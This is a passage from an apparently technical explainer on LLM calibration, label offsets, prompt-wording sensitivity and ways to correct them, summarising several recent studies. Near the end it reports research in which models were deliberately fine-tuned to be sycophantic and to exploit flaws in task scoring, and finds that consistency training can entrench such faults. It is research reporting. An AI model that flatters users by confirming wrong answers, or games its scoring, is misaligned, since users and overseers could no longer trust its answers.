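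Iqbal and colleagues found a more serious failure on financial sentiment and hate speech. When they used the scores for empty inputs to correct the labels, performance got worse for every model they hadn't trained on the task. This is probably because an empty message is neutral and harmless, so a high score for "neutral" doesn't reveal a bias. The check suits tasks where an empty input gives no reason to prefer any label, such as choosing between "positive" and "negative".

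### Finding a label offset from average scores

For the other check, the developer averages the model's scores for each label over a set of real, unlabelled texts. If the model is well calibrated, the average score for a label should match the share of texts that belong to it.

Iqbal and colleagues calculated the average score that three models gave each label. On financial news, 59.5% of the sentences were neutral, but Jev gave "neutral" an average score of 41.0%, and another model, Nimble-9B, gave it only 22.7%. On a dataset of offensive posts, all three gave "hate speech" an average between 44% and 58%, although it made up 30.9% of the posts. On questions sorted by type, Jev's averages were all within 5.2 percentage points of the true shares.

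Judging a single model this way requires at least a rough idea of the true shares, but comparing two checkpoints doesn't. Both checkpoints label the same texts, so any change in the averages must come from the model.

Sharpening can also change the averages. If every item scored 0.60 for "positive", sharpening by 2.5 would raise the average to 0.73 without changing any labels. The developer should also compare how often each label scores highest, which sharpening can't affect. That comparison can miss changes that cancel out, such as 50 reviews switching from positive to negative while 50 others switch the opposite way. Counting the items whose label differs between the two checkpoints would reveal those changes.

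### Comparing a tuned model with its starting point

The study by Iqbal and colleagues shows how to detect side effects of tuning, which makes it a useful guide for testing preference training. Its results don't show what preference training does, however, because it examined typed decision models. These models return probabilities for a list of options that the user supplies, and their developers tune them to make such decisions, not to produce answers that people prefer.

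The cleanest comparison involved Nimble-9B, which is Qwen3.5-9B plus an adapter, a small set of added weights that its developer trained on 2,676 synthetic examples. The researchers tested the model with and without the adapter, using identical prompts and reading the answer from the label scores both times, so any difference came from the adapter.

The researchers also tried to keep the options from revealing the answer. In an early version of the two tests on user requests, each option list contained the correct label and its closest alternatives. A classifier given only the list could identify the correct label for 97.6% of items in one dataset, so they switched to fixed groups of options.

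Before the final runs, the researchers specified 35 tests and recorded digital fingerprints of the code and settings. Twenty of the tests compared two tuned models with their starting models on five datasets, using ECE and Macro-F1. Macro-F1 combines precision and recall for each label, then averages the results across labels, so a rare label counts as much as a common one.

Fixing the tests in advance limits the temptation to report only the striking results, but running 35 tests still produces some false alarms. The researchers corrected for this with the Holm method, under which the smallest p-value must be below 0.05 ÷ 35, or about 0.0014. The p-value in the invented example, 0.0016 before rounding, would have narrowly missed this threshold.

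These are the results for Qwen3.5-9B without and with the adapter:

| Dataset | Macro-F1 | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| CLINC150 (user requests) | 95.5 → 96.2 | 0.020 → 0.008 |
| HWU64 (user requests) | 88.4 → 89.6 | 0.078 → 0.035 |
| Financial sentiment | 74.9 → 62.9 | 0.168 → 0.263 |
| Hate speech | 48.7 → 47.0 | 0.340 → 0.336 |
| Question type | 90.3 → 87.2 | 0.061 → 0.043 |

Testing only on user requests would have made the tuning look harmless, because the adapter improved calibration on both sets of them. On financial sentiment, it made calibration worse and lowered Macro-F1 by 12 points. The differences on hate speech and question type were not statistically significant.

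Most of the loss on financial sentiment came from neutral sentences. The share the model recognised fell from 64% to 36%, while it recognised more of the positive and negative sentences. It labelled 285 of the 565 neutral sentences positive, compared with 159 without the adapter. This looks like a label offset away from "neutral", and the low average score for that label also suggests this. Iqbal and colleagues suggest that the synthetic training examples may reflect a different definition of neutral financial news, but they couldn't inspect the full training data.

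### When the prompt format favours one version

The other pair shows that the prompt format can create an apparent gain even when both models receive the same prompts. Tev1-4B scored 10 points higher than its starting model, Qwen3.5-4B, on financial sentiment, but the prompts followed the format used to train Tev1-4B. In two ordinary formats, Qwen3.5-4B's Macro-F1 rose from 63.5 to 73.1 and 72.2, and Tev1-4B's advantage disappeared.

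Nimble-9B's loss persisted when the researchers made the same check. It was still 6.3 points in one ordinary format and 8.2 in the other.

The same problem exists for preference training, because a chat format may suit the later checkpoint better than the earlier one, even when both get identical prompts. A developer should repeat the comparison in several formats, including at least one that suits the earlier checkpoint.

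Tests chosen in advance can still be unrepresentative. Iqbal and colleagues tested whether changing the label frequencies harmed Jev's calibration more than that of a classifier trained on the task. In 50 random scenarios fixed beforehand, Jev's calibration error on financial sentiment grew by 1.7 percentage points more than the classifier's. Over 2,000 scenarios, the average difference was only 0.4 points. They disclosed that they had also used the financial test data in trial runs before fixing the tests. A handful of paraphrases could be just as unrepresentative, so a developer should check whether any increase in flips also appears with a fresh set of wordings.

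## Can the side effects be removed?

Sharpening is the easiest side effect to remove, because dividing the log-odds by the right number reverses it. Removing a label offset requires adjusting the scores of particular labels. If the offset changes with the wording of the prompt, no single adjustment works for every prompt, so the developer has to retrain the model or the user has to combine answers from several prompts. Developers can also limit the side effects by mixing pre-training text into preference training, correcting the reward, or averaging the weights from before and after preference training.

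### Temperature scaling

In temperature scaling, the user chooses the temperature that makes the scores best match accuracy on a set of labelled items. Like sharpening, this leaves every item's top label unchanged, so it can't change accuracy or undo a label flip.

Suppose a review scored 0.55 for "positive" before preference training, a log-odds of 0.20. Training then multiplies the log-odds by 2.5 and adds an offset of −1. The log-odds become −0.50, so the score falls to 0.38 and the label flips to "negative". Dividing the new log-odds by a temperature of 2.5 raises the score to 0.45, but the label is still "negative". Restoring the original 0.55 also requires removing the offset.

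The best temperature varies widely between tasks, as He and colleagues found, so the user needs either labelled items from each task or a well-calibrated base model as a reference.

### Preference collapse

*Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (Xiao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) attributes overconfidence to preference collapse, in which a model favours one answer more strongly than people do. The formula for the RLHF optimum shows how this can happen. If 70% of people prefer answer A to answer B, the fitted reward gap is 0.85. A model that starts with even odds and reaches the optimum with β at 0.1 will choose A over B more than 99.9% of the time. It would match the 70% only if β were 1.

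Xiao and colleagues argue that preference collapse carries over to multiple-choice questions, where the model puts most of its probability on one letter whether or not that letter is correct. Their experiments show this overconfidence but don't test whether preference collapse caused it.

They then ask when a model can regain calibration without losing accuracy. Their threshold is the highest accuracy a model can have with an ECE of exactly zero. A model below the threshold is "calibratable", meaning that perfect calibration is possible at its current accuracy. A model above it is "non-calibratable", because no perfectly calibrated model is that accurate. They expect a well-trained model's ECE to be at most twice its distance from the threshold. If the threshold is 60%, as in their illustration, the limit is 0.10 at 55% accuracy and 0.20 at 70%.

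A developer can't tell from the theory which side of the threshold a real model is on, and Xiao and colleagues leave open how to find out. Corrections made after training can also get around the limit. For example, giving every preferred label a confidence equal to the model's overall accuracy would bring ECE to zero without changing any labels, but the scores would no longer help a user choose which items to check.

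### Restoring calibration with supervised tuning

For models below the threshold, Xiao and colleagues propose calibration-aware fine-tuning (CFT), which is ordinary supervised tuning on questions with known answers. A second method, regularised CFT (RCFT), also trains the model to predict the text of the question, which raises accuracy. They expect the higher accuracy to push the model above the threshold, so they add a penalty for miscalibration.

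The training questions are grouped by the model's confidence, and the penalty moves the confidence in each group towards the share of questions the model gets right. If the model is right on 60% of the questions where its confidence is between 0.8 and 0.9, the target for its preferred option on those questions becomes 0.6.

The team trained four models on 3,000 questions from MMLU, medical entrance exams and a school science test, then tested them on 2,000 other questions from the same sources. The table gives ECE, with accuracy in brackets.

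| Model | Alignment method | Before | Temperature scaling | CFT | RCFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | DPO | 0.195 (62.3%) | 0.113 (62.3%) | 0.024 (64.1%) | 0.090 (83.4%) |
| OLMo 2 7B | DPO | 0.156 (62.1%) | 0.067 (62.1%) | 0.054 (66.1%) | 0.099 (85.1%) |
| Mistral 7B | DPO | 0.201 (63.3%) | 0.080 (63.3%) | 0.065 (65.1%) | 0.098 (83.0%) |
| Vicuna 7B | Described as RLHF | 0.142 (43.4%) | 0.060 (43.4%) | 0.038 (44.8%) | 0.047 (60.2%) |

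CFT gave the lowest ECE for every model and raised accuracy slightly. It also did little harm to the quality of the models' replies, which GPT-4 rated above the original models' replies in 46% to 62% of comparisons.

The results are more informative about DPO than about RLHF. The main text describes Vicuna as trained with RLHF, but the appendix says its developers fine-tuned it on user-shared conversations, which is instruction tuning.

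CFT's advantage over temperature scaling is also smaller in other tests. On a different set of science questions, CFT had a much lower ECE for OLMo and Mistral, but temperature scaling was slightly better for the other two models. When the researchers measured calibration over all the answer letters instead of just the preferred one, temperature scaling beat CFT on all four models in the main test. Their plots for Llama show different errors for different letters, which partly cancel out when combined, so some letters may still have had an offset.

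For the three DPO models, the calibration penalty in RCFT lowered accuracy by 3 to 8 points and barely changed ECE. For Vicuna, it reduced ECE from 0.122 to 0.047 but also cut accuracy from 83.2% to 60.2%. RCFT's large gains in accuracy did not carry over to the other science questions, where its accuracy was within 1.4 points of CFT's.

### Training the token that gives the decision

Models that reason before answering pose a further problem. In *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models of three sizes on 500 examples from OpenAI's content-moderation dataset, labelled "safe" or "unsafe". They also tested the models on XSTest, a set of prompts designed to reveal exaggerated caution, without training on it. They measured confidence as the probability of the decision token, which gives the final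 label.

One version of each model learned through supervised tuning to give a label immediately. Another reasoned first and learned through GRPO, with a reward based on correctness rather than human preference: 1 for a correct label and 0 for a wrong one. Each entry gives accuracy, then ECE. The last column shows the team's own method.

| Test | Size | Before | Supervised tuning | GRPO | GRPO with decision-token loss |
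|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderation | 1.7B | 82.2%, 0.162 | 83.7%, 0.035 | 87.8%, 0.122 | 88.6%, 0.087 |
| Moderation | 4B | 74.1%, 0.243 | 87.5%, 0.053 | 89.0%, 0.110 | 89.6%, 0.071 |
| Moderation | 8B | 81.8%, 0.173 | 88.1%, 0.039 | 88.8%, 0.107 | 88.5%, 0.071 |
| XSTest | 1.7B | 74.9%, 0.230 | 76.0%, 0.119 | 79.8%, 0.202 | 80.0%, 0.155 |
| XSTest | 4B | 80.9%, 0.182 | 86.2%, 0.083 | 87.8%, 0.122 | 87.6%, 0.089 |
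| XSTest | 8B | 83.6%, 0.155 | 86.8%, 0.068 | 86.2%, 0.135 | 88.7%, 0.064 |

GRPO was usually more accurate than supervised tuning but much worse calibrated. To find out why, the researchers sampled 64 replies to each prompt from the models before training. In at least 94% of the replies, the decision token had a probability above 0.99, so GRPO had almost no moderate-confidence replies to reinforce.

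Yaldiz and colleagues then replaced the model's reasoning with reasoning from another item that had led to a different label. The model switched to that label at least 92% of the time, again giving it a probability close to 1. They conclude that the decision token merely restates the conclusion of the reasoning. Its probability therefore doesn't reflect the chance that the reasoning is wrong.

One proposed remedy adds a separate loss for the decision token. This loss trains the model to give the chosen label a score of 1 when the answer is correct and to give every label an equal score when it is wrong.

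This loss leaves some overconfidence even in theory. Suppose a two-label model is right on 70% of one kind of item, and its scores can't separate those items from the other 30%. The average target for its top-scoring label is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85, so the loss is lowest at a score of 0.85 instead of 0.70. On the moderation data, where accuracy was close to 89%, the same calculation gives a gap of 0.05 to 0.06 between score and accuracy, which would account for most of the remaining ECE.

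The method can also reduce accuracy. On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions, it lowered ECE at all three model sizes but reduced accuracy by 2.7 points for the 4B model and 1.4 points for the 8B model, compared with ordinary GRPO. The researchers used the test set to pick the best checkpoint from each run, so all the trained models might do worse on new data.

Correcting the scores after ordinary GRPO often worked better than changing the training. Isotonic regression uses labelled items to map each score to an estimated accuracy, and never maps a higher score to a lower accuracy. The team fitted it to moderation examples, and it gave the GRPO models a lower ECE than the decision-token loss did in five of six comparisons. For the 8B model, ECE fell from 0.107 to 0.041 on moderation and from 0.135 to 0.016 on XSTest. Combining isotonic regression with the decision-token loss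 lowered ECE further in five of the six.

### Correcting a label offset

Platt scaling, which Yaldiz and colleagues also tried, can correct sharpening and a constant offset together. In a two-label task, the user fits two numbers, a and b, to labelled items:

corrected log-odds = a × log-odds + b

In the review example, setting both numbers to 0.4 changes the log-odds from −0.50 back to 0.20 and restores the "positive" label. The user has to apply the formula to the log-odds of one particular label, such as "positive", because applying it to the confidence in whichever label the model ranked first would change the confidence but not the label.

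A developer with matched checkpoints can instead derive both numbers from the plot of log-odds before and after training described above. However, this recovers the earlier model's labels, including its mistakes, and works only for items that lie close to a straight line on the plot.

Without the earlier checkpoint or any correct labels, a user can estimate the offset from an empty input or from average scores, though both estimates can be wrong. For questions with lettered options, *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026) describes PriDe, a method that reorders the options on a few items to estimate the model's bias towards certain letters, then removes that bias from its scores on the rest.

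None of these corrections will reliably stop the predicted label from changing with the prompt's wording if they use the same values for every prompt. If the offset is −0.5 under one instruction and 0.2 under another, each instruction needs its own correction.

### Supervised tuning with one instruction

Choi (2026), in *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?*, tested whether training a model on a task also makes it less sensitive to how the instruction is worded. Choi trained models to judge whether a passage answers a search query, using a single instruction in each training run. Choi then used ten new paraphrases of the instruction to rank passages by the difference between the two labels' log-probabilities, and scored the top ten results from 0 to 1.

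This table gives the standard deviation of that score over the ten paraphrases. The short training instruction was to judge whether the passage answers the query, while the detailed one included a long definition of relevance.

| Model | Before | Short instruction | Detailed instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.0905 | 0.0265 | 0.0299 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0332 | 0.0143 | 0.0152 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.0126 | 0.0086 | 0.0189 |
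| Gemma-2-9B | 0.0086 | 0.0059 | 0.0083 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.0174 | 0.0165 | 0.0155 |

Training cut sensitivity by more than half in the two smaller Qwen3 models. In the 8B model, the change was not statistically significant with either the short or the detailed instruction, but the difference between the two instructions was. A third instruction, also more explicit than the short one, gave a result similar to that of the detailed one. Mistral didn't show this pattern, so these results aren't a general reason to prefer short instructions.

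The result again depended on how the answer was read. When Choi trained Qwen3-8B to judge whether products matched a search, the spread of accuracy in written answers rose from 1.2 percentage points to 1.4 or 1.7, depending on the training instruction. With label scores, the spread fell from 1.4 points to 1.2 or stayed at 1.4. Formatting failures can't explain this difference, because 99.8% of the written answers were valid labels.

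Part of the increase may have come from the wording used in training, which was also one of the ten test wordings in this experiment. One model's written answers were 70.3% accurate with its training instruction, but no more than 68.3% with any other. A user who keeps to the trained wording would get the higher accuracy.

All of Choi's models were already instruction-tuned, so the study tests a fix for the sensitivity, not its cause. It also measures the spread of overall scores, which can stay small even when many individual labels change.

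### Supervised tuning with many instructions

Sadrieh looked at items that a model gets right under some wordings and wrong under others. On average, 54% of this variation arose because different wordings suit different items, rather than because some wordings are more accurate overall. For example, suppose 20% of items vary, and accuracy is 80% with the best wording and 75% with the worst. The difference in overall accuracy accounts for 5 of the 20 points, and the other 15, or 75%, arise because different wordings suit different items.

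The obvious remedy is to train on several wordings of each example. Sadrieh found that, for 57% of the trainable weights, at least two wordings had gradients with opposite signs, meaning that the weight would have to move in opposite directions to reduce the loss on each. Averaging the gradients across wordings cancelled about a fifth of their size.

A method called Prompt-TIES reduces this cancellation in three steps:

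1. Calculate a separate gradient for each wording and discard the smallest values.
2. For each weight, add up the remaining values to find which direction has the larger total.
3. Average only the values that point in that direction.

If three wordings produce gradients of 0.5, 0.3 and −0.2 for the same weight, the ordinary average is 0.2. Prompt-TIES averages only the two positive values, which gives 0.4. A variant, Prompt-DARE, discards values at random and enlarges the rest to compensate.

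Sadrieh tested the methods on four models from two families. When training updated all the weights, the two methods nearly halved the variance in correctness across wordings for the same item, with little loss of accuracy. Training on several wordings alone raised average accuracy the most but didn't reliably reduce this variance. Two more elaborate methods, which penalise differences between the model's outputs or internal representations for different wordings, didn't reliably reduce it either.

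The main drawback is memory use. The developer has to store a gradient for every wording, so ten wordings need ten times as much gradient memory as one, although the developer can divide it among several processors.

### When consistency preserves mistakes

Training a model to label an item the same way under every wording can make its labels more consistent without making them more accurate, because the model may give the same wrong label every time.

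In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) tested seven methods that train a model to give consistent answers without supplying correct ones. Some of the methods generate several replies and train the model on the one it rates most likely. Others keep only answers that agree across formats, or train the model to respond the same way with and without a misleading cue.

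Africa and Mani first fine-tuned models to have particular faults. One was sycophancy, measured by how often a model confirmed a user's wrong answer to a maths problem. Consistency training reduced sycophancy in only 25% of 174 runs. For Llama 3.1, it raised the sycophancy rate by an average of 19.8 percentage points in the base models but lowered it by 0.2 points in the instruction-tuned releases. Africa and Mani credit RLHF with protecting the releases, but these had also been instruction-tuned, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the two stages.

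Consistency training generally reduced another fault, the tendency to exploit flaws in how a task is scored. The researchers suggest that the training reinforces faults that take much the same form each time and tends to remove those that vary between replies. Sycophantic replies followed a fixed pattern of agreement and praise. When the team trained models on a single reply to each prompt, without scoring or selecting replies, sycophancy hardly changed. This suggests that selecting replies contributed to the increase in sycophancy.

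In one experiment, on text classification, the researchers taught models a false shortcut for judging restaurant reviews, such as linking the word "ambiance" to certain sentiment scores. Consistency training reduced reliance on the shortcut in only half of 173 runs, so it had no systematic effect.

The researchers induced all these faults deliberately, but consistency training could also entrench a classifier's ordinary mistakes. Suppose a model labels a sarcastic, negative review "positive" under eight of ten wordings. Training it towards its own majority answer could remove the flips by making it wrong under all ten. Prompt-TIES carries less of this risk because it trains on correct labels. Developers who train for consistency should check accuracy afterwards as well as flips.

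### Options without access to the weights

Users who can only send prompts have several options, but each addresses only some of the faults.

| Measure | Fault it addresses | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fit a temperature or isotonic curve | Overconfidence | Labelled items for each task, and access to label scores |
| Ask the model to state its confidence | Overconfidence | Longer replies, and labelled items to test the prompt |
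| Subtract an estimated offset | Constant lean towards a label | A few extra calls or a batch of unlabelled items, and access to label scores |
| Write a clearer prompt or add worked examples | Dependence on wording | More text in every call |
| Search automatically for a better prompt | Dependence on wording | Many trial calls, repeated for each new task |
| Combine labels from several wordings | Dependence on wording | One call per wording for each item |

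These measures don't change the model, so the faults return when the user stops applying the measures. Keeping the same prompt wording throughout a project takes no extra effort and prevents answers from changing because the prompt was reworded, but the results then depend on whichever wording the user chose.

Some providers don't return token probabilities, which rules out corrections based on label scores. A majority vote over several prompt wordings needs only the labels. With two possible labels and three wordings, classifying 10,000 posts would normally take 30,000 calls. But if the first two wordings give the same label, the third can't change the result, so the user needs it only for posts where they differ. If they differ on 8% of posts, the total falls to 20,800 calls. The vote won't correct a label offset that all three wordings share. To find one, the user still needs to check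 a sample of posts by hand, including some for which the first two wordings gave the same label.
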